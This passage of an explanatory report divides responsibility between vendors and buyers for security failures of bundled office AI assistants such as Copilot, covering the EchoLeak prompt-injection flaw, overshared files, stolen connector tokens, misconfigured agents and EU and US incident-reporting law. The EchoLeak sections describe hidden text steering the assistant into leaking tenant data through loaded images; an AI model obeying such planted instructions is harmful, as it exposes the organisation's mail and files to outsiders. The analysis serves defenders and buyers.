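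Microsoft rejects the CMA's view. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them alongside competing services. Microsoft argued in its formal response that the proposed scope was too broad and that commercial success isn't evidence of entrenched market power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Google, which sells a rival suite, supported the proposal.

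The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for a final decision. The CMA published the responses to its consultation on 2 December. Designation would not impose any requirements by itself, and the proposal does not change any customer's contract.

This is a competition case, and the CMA isn't judging whether Copilot is secure, but the outcome could improve or weaken security. If customers could replace Copilot more easily, they would have a better chance of getting the clauses they want, and they could choose an assistant with fewer ways for data to leave. But a rival assistant needs its own access to the tenant's mail and files, so rules that open the suite to more products could mean more connectors, with more tokens stored on more suppliers' servers.

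A UK organization renewing its agreement this winter could ask for a one-year term, or for the right to reopen the terms on bundled AI if the CMA imposes requirements. A three-year commitment signed in January would run until 2030, and the organization would have little bargaining power in the meantime.

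## What the vendor and the buyer each answer for

A contract can divide responsibility in any way the two sides agree, but most buyers sign the vendor's standard terms, which leave many failures unassigned. Three questions help to judge who should answer for a failure:

1. Who could have prevented it?
2. Who could have known of it?
3. Who gained from the choice that allowed it?

The most important question is usually who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that this party should generally bear the loss, because it then has a reason to prevent the next one. It also matters who knew about the risk and the available controls, since a customer can't use a switch they don't know about. Asking who gained is a check on judgement, because people who profit from a risky choice tend to underrate the risk. But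 gaining from an assistant doesn't prove fault, and buyers gain from assistants as well as vendors.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud vendors already divide security work with their customers under a standard arrangement called the shared responsibility model. A customer that rents bare servers secures nearly everything it runs on them, while the vendor does most of the security work for a finished application, such as an office suite. For such applications, including Workspace, Google Cloud accepts "the bulk of the security responsibilities" and leaves the customer responsible for access controls and the data it chooses to store.

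Microsoft extends the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing an application into three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer gathers the material for each request and connects plugins and other data sources. The usage layer covers people, accounts, devices and company policy. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it, although the vendor may let the customer configure a control through a setting.

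For Copilot, Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes Microsoft responsible for the whole application: the model, the infrastructure, the safety systems and the governance of plugins. Customers manage permissions, classify their data, train staff, make sure people review the output, and work out which laws apply to them.

The provision about settings matters a great deal for a bundled assistant, because each time the vendor adds a setting, customers become responsible for noticing it and deciding how to configure it. Responsibility can therefore move to the buyer without any change to the contract. The published division of responsibility can also lag behind the product. Microsoft's overview describes models running in a Microsoft-controlled environment, but since July 2026 Copilot requests can also go to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

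Google says the shared responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". It prefers "shared fate", in which the vendor also supplies secure starting configurations, firm advice and help with insurance, though it admits that the two sides' duties during an incident aren't easily defined. Google attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration and says customers need good practice by default. A buyer could cite that position when asking Google why the Gemini app is on by default in Workspace.

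Customers bear more of the responsibility for agents they build themselves. On Google's platform for building agents, Google Cloud expects customers to control access, secure what they build, watch for incidents and report them. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, interprets Microsoft's position on Agent 365 similarly. In its reading, Microsoft provides the means to observe and restrict agents, and the customer is responsible for the outcome of what they do under human authority. SoftwareOne considers this reasonable but advises customers not to treat it as settled.

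Vendors wrote these responsibility models, which set out who does which work, not who bears the losses. A customer may be responsible for a setting and still have a fair complaint about how the vendor designed it.

### A flaw inside the assistant

EchoLeak is the clearest case of vendor responsibility, because Microsoft operated every control on the attack path and knew of the flaw for months before customers did. Microsoft also gained from selling an assistant that could read outside email and display images, although its customers wanted those features.

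Microsoft is responsible for letting the assistant's answers load images from other sites, which gave data a way out. A vendor can prevent this through ordinary software design, without solving prompt injection. Microsoft's best defense is that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to hidden instructions, that it fixed the flaw before publication, and that the flaw affected no customers. The first point excuses Microsoft only for the model following hidden instructions. The buyer is responsible only for how much data the assistant could reach.

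#### The dispute over server-side fixes

A server-side fix, which the vendor makes in its own cloud, protects every customer without their having to do anything. People in more than a million companies use Copilot. If each company had to install a patch and 99 percent did so within a month, more than 10,000 would still be exposed.

But customers can't verify the EchoLeak fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability tracker, has a one-sentence official description, two severity scores (9.3 and 7.5), a tag for flaws in software that only the vendor hosts, and a statement that Microsoft has addressed the problem. An administrator could compare version numbers for installed software, but for Copilot, which Microsoft hosts, the only independent check is to try the attack. Microsoft's terms forbid customers from intentionally circumventing Copilot's safety filters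 or trying to manipulate its standing instructions, so a customer that wants to retest a fix should get written permission first.

Customers also struggle to find out whether anyone attacked them, because much of the evidence is in the vendor's records. The vendor can fairly reply that it can search all customers' records at once, which no single customer could do, and that publishing more detail would help attackers find the next variant.

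That is a good reason to withhold technical detail, but not to keep a customer from learning the result for its own tenant. A useful notice would state when the flaw was open, which records the vendor searched, how far back those records went and whether anything in this tenant matched. "No evidence of exploitation" is much more reassuring if the records cover the whole period rather than just the last month. A vendor that has made such a statement publicly has presumably already done the search, so telling each tenant its result should add fairly little work.

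### Overshared files

The buyer could have prevented this failure by restricting access to the payroll folder, and it had the reports it needed to find the problem. Microsoft therefore has a strong defense. Copilot opens only files the employee already had permission to open, only the customer knows which files should be private, and Microsoft provides tools to find and hide them. Delaying the assistant until every customer had fixed its file permissions would also penalize those that had already done so.

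Yet oversharing was already publicly known when Copilot went on sale in 2023. Security Magazine had reported on it four years earlier. Some of the causes Microsoft now lists are features it designed, such as the option to share a file with the whole company. Before Copilot was activated, Microsoft could have shown each administrator the number of files shared this way (40,000 at the hypothetical firm described earlier) and asked for confirmation.

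The buyer is still responsible for most of this failure, but the vendor bears more of the responsibility if it switched on the assistant at short notice, because the buyer had less chance to do the audit. A company that bought Copilot and skipped the audit has a weak complaint against the vendor.

### Defaults, tokens and home-made agents

Responsibility for a risky default should shift from the vendor to the buyer over time. The vendor chooses the setting for everyone, knows about the change first and gains from the extra use. After a week's notice, it should answer for most of what goes wrong, but after a year the buyer should, because it has had ample time to choose. The vendor can reply that it announced the change, that most customers want the feature, and that an approved assistant keeps staff away from consumer tools. These points support offering the feature more than they support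 switching it on before customers have tested it. The vendor should remain responsible if it overrides a choice the buyer has already made.

A stolen connector token involves a third party, which the usual two-column diagram of vendor and buyer responsibilities leaves out. In the Salesloft Drift theft, the supplier lost the tokens and was best placed to protect them. The buyers had approved the access. The platform holding the data can argue that the token was valid, that the customer authorized the app and that its own software had no flaw. That is a good defense for the theft itself, but it doesn't cover the limits on a token, such as how long it lasts and which network addresses may use it, because the platform decides whether customers can set them. If the platform offers those limits, a buyer that ignores them shares the blame.

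The last case is an employee who builds an agent that lets colleagues use the employee's own access to the payroll system. The employer answers for most of this, since it decides who may build agents and who reviews them. But Microsoft leaves its restriction on makers' credentials off by default. It sells both the tool for building agents and Agent 365, whose listed features include detecting misconfigured agents. Microsoft's best reply is that software can't distinguish a careless shortcut from a deliberate design, and that scheduled agents need stored credentials to run. This justifies keeping the option to use makers' credentials, but with the restriction on by default.

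The table gives the resulting division. The party named first in each cell has the main duty.

| Failure | Prevention | Detection | Repair | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw inside the assistant | Vendor | Vendor, helped by outside researchers | Vendor | Vendor tells the buyer, who tells regulators and the people affected |
| Overshared files | Buyer, after a warning from the vendor | Buyer, using the vendor's reports | Buyer | Buyer |
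| Risky default | Vendor at first, buyer after fair notice | Buyer, if the vendor shows the current setting clearly | Buyer changes the setting, vendor preserves the choice | Vendor before the change, buyer after a leak |
| Stolen connector token | Supplier, then buyer and platform through limits on the token | Supplier, and buyer through its logs | Supplier and platform revoke tokens, buyer replaces its own keys | Supplier tells the buyer, who tells regulators and the people affected |
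| Misconfigured agent | Buyer, with safe defaults from the vendor | Buyer, using the vendor's logs | Buyer | Buyer |

Even when the buyer is mainly responsible for detecting a failure, it depends on the vendor's reports, settings pages or logs. If Copilot leaves a file out of the audit log, as it did in 2025, the vendor should answer for the delay in finding a leak, whoever caused the leak.

### Data protection and incident reporting in the EU

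The law assigns some responsibilities to the vendor and the buyer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer is normally the controller of the personal data in its mail and files, and Microsoft describes itself as a processor for Copilot. Controllers and processors must both take appropriate security measures.

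People harmed by a GDPR violation can claim compensation from a controller involved in the processing. The controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can recover the other's share. A processor also answers to the controller for its subprocessors' failures, so Microsoft can't simply refer a customer to OpenAI.

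Three other laws cover security incidents more broadly. NIS2 is a directive, which each member state implements in its own law. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and also to cloud providers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and its incident rules replace those of NIS2 for these firms. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) places duties on the makers of software and connected devices.

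| Law | Who reports, and to whom | First report | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller to the data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Notice to the people affected if the risk is high |
| GDPR | Processor to the controller | Without undue delay | Help with the controller's own report |
| NIS2 | Covered organization to the national authority or response team | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later |
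| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report a month later |
| CRA | Manufacturer to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours after learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident | Fuller report at 72 hours, then a final report |

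If a bank learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that its assistant has leaked customers' records, and classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., its first DORA report is due by 7 p.m. that day and its GDPR report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The bank needs facts from the vendor to meet either deadline properly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial firms some of the protections that other customers have to negotiate. A financial firm stays fully responsible for its own compliance when it buys technology, but its contract must oblige the supplier to help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed in advance. European supervisors also now directly oversee 19 technology suppliers that they designated as critical in November 2025, including Microsoft and Google Cloud.

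If a vendor fixes a flaw and there is no sign that anyone exploited it, none of these laws gives customers a general right to be told. A GDPR breach requires actual loss, alteration, disclosure or access, so a weakness alone doesn't qualify. The confidential-mail fault of early 2026 may not qualify either.

The GDPR's breach-reporting rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The proposals include longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organizations must report, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted in November that no right or duty had changed yet.

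### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches into the cloud

The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates products and covers cloud services only as part of a product. The European Commission published guidance on the act's scope on 27 July 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that an app a user installs is covered, while a web application opened only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and if the product would lose one of its functions without it.

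On that reading, the law probably doesn't cover Copilot in a browser, but it probably does cover the cloud service behind the Copilot button in an installed copy of Word. The same server could be covered or not, depending on how the employee reached it. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and, as Jones Day (2026) explains, cover products already on the market. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak flaws after that date. But the duty to report a flaw applies only if attackers are actively exploiting it, and Cato knew of no real attacks. Microsoft therefore had no exploited flaw to report unless it knew of attacks that Cato did not.

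Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, including one to ship products with a secure default configuration. Manufacturers will have to assess risks against a legal standard rather than their own commercial strategy. Orrick notes that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design or functions if available measures can't reduce a risk enough. Prompt injection could become a test of that rule, because a vendor that can't make the model resistant to it might have to block the routes through which data can leave.

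Bundling could also trigger a new assessment. An update can make a product legally new if it significantly changes the risk in ways the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, for instance by altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. Adding an assistant to an installed mail program might well count as such an update.

### The AI Act after its delay

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and an assistant that summarizes mail normally isn't one. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, makes clear that software meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience doesn't serve a safety function. This largely removes one basis for classifying such software as high-risk.

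The other route is a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment. The rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 as first planned, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A recruiter who uses a general assistant to rank job applicants could bring the system into this category. A company that repurposes a supplier's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The buyer, not Microsoft or Google, might then have to show that the system is accurate and secure, so it should decide now whether to forbid such uses.

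The Act's AI literacy duty already applies to nearly every organization that uses an assistant at work. It used to require a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since the amendment, employers have to take measures to support that literacy, and compliance is easier to prove. A short course on how assistants can follow hidden instructions would be a sensible measure to include.

### The United States, and what courts have decided

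Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal data-protection statute. Every state has its own breach-notification law. These laws typically require the company that owns the data to notify the people affected, and a company that holds the data for it to notify the owner, much as the GDPR does. Federal rules add duties for particular sectors, such as health care. Under rules adopted in 2023, listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident after judging it material. Between two businesses, the contract and its liability cap usually determine who bears the loss.

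In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a loss caused by an AI assistant, a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its customer-service chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling supports holding an organization responsible for what its assistant tells outsiders. However, the case involved no attacker, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from the software's supplier.

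Regulators have acted against both customers and suppliers over other failures in business software. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data-protection law, and directed its orders at the Commission, the customer. A year later Britain's data regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million for security failings before a ransomware attack, the regulator's first fine on a data processor.

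None of these decisions settles how a vendor and a buyer should divide a loss after hidden text hijacks a suite assistant. EchoLeak and ReLeak offered no obvious test case because neither has a known victim. A buyer that suffers a loss should have a lawyer check for newer rulings in its jurisdiction before accepting the vendor's account of who is responsible.
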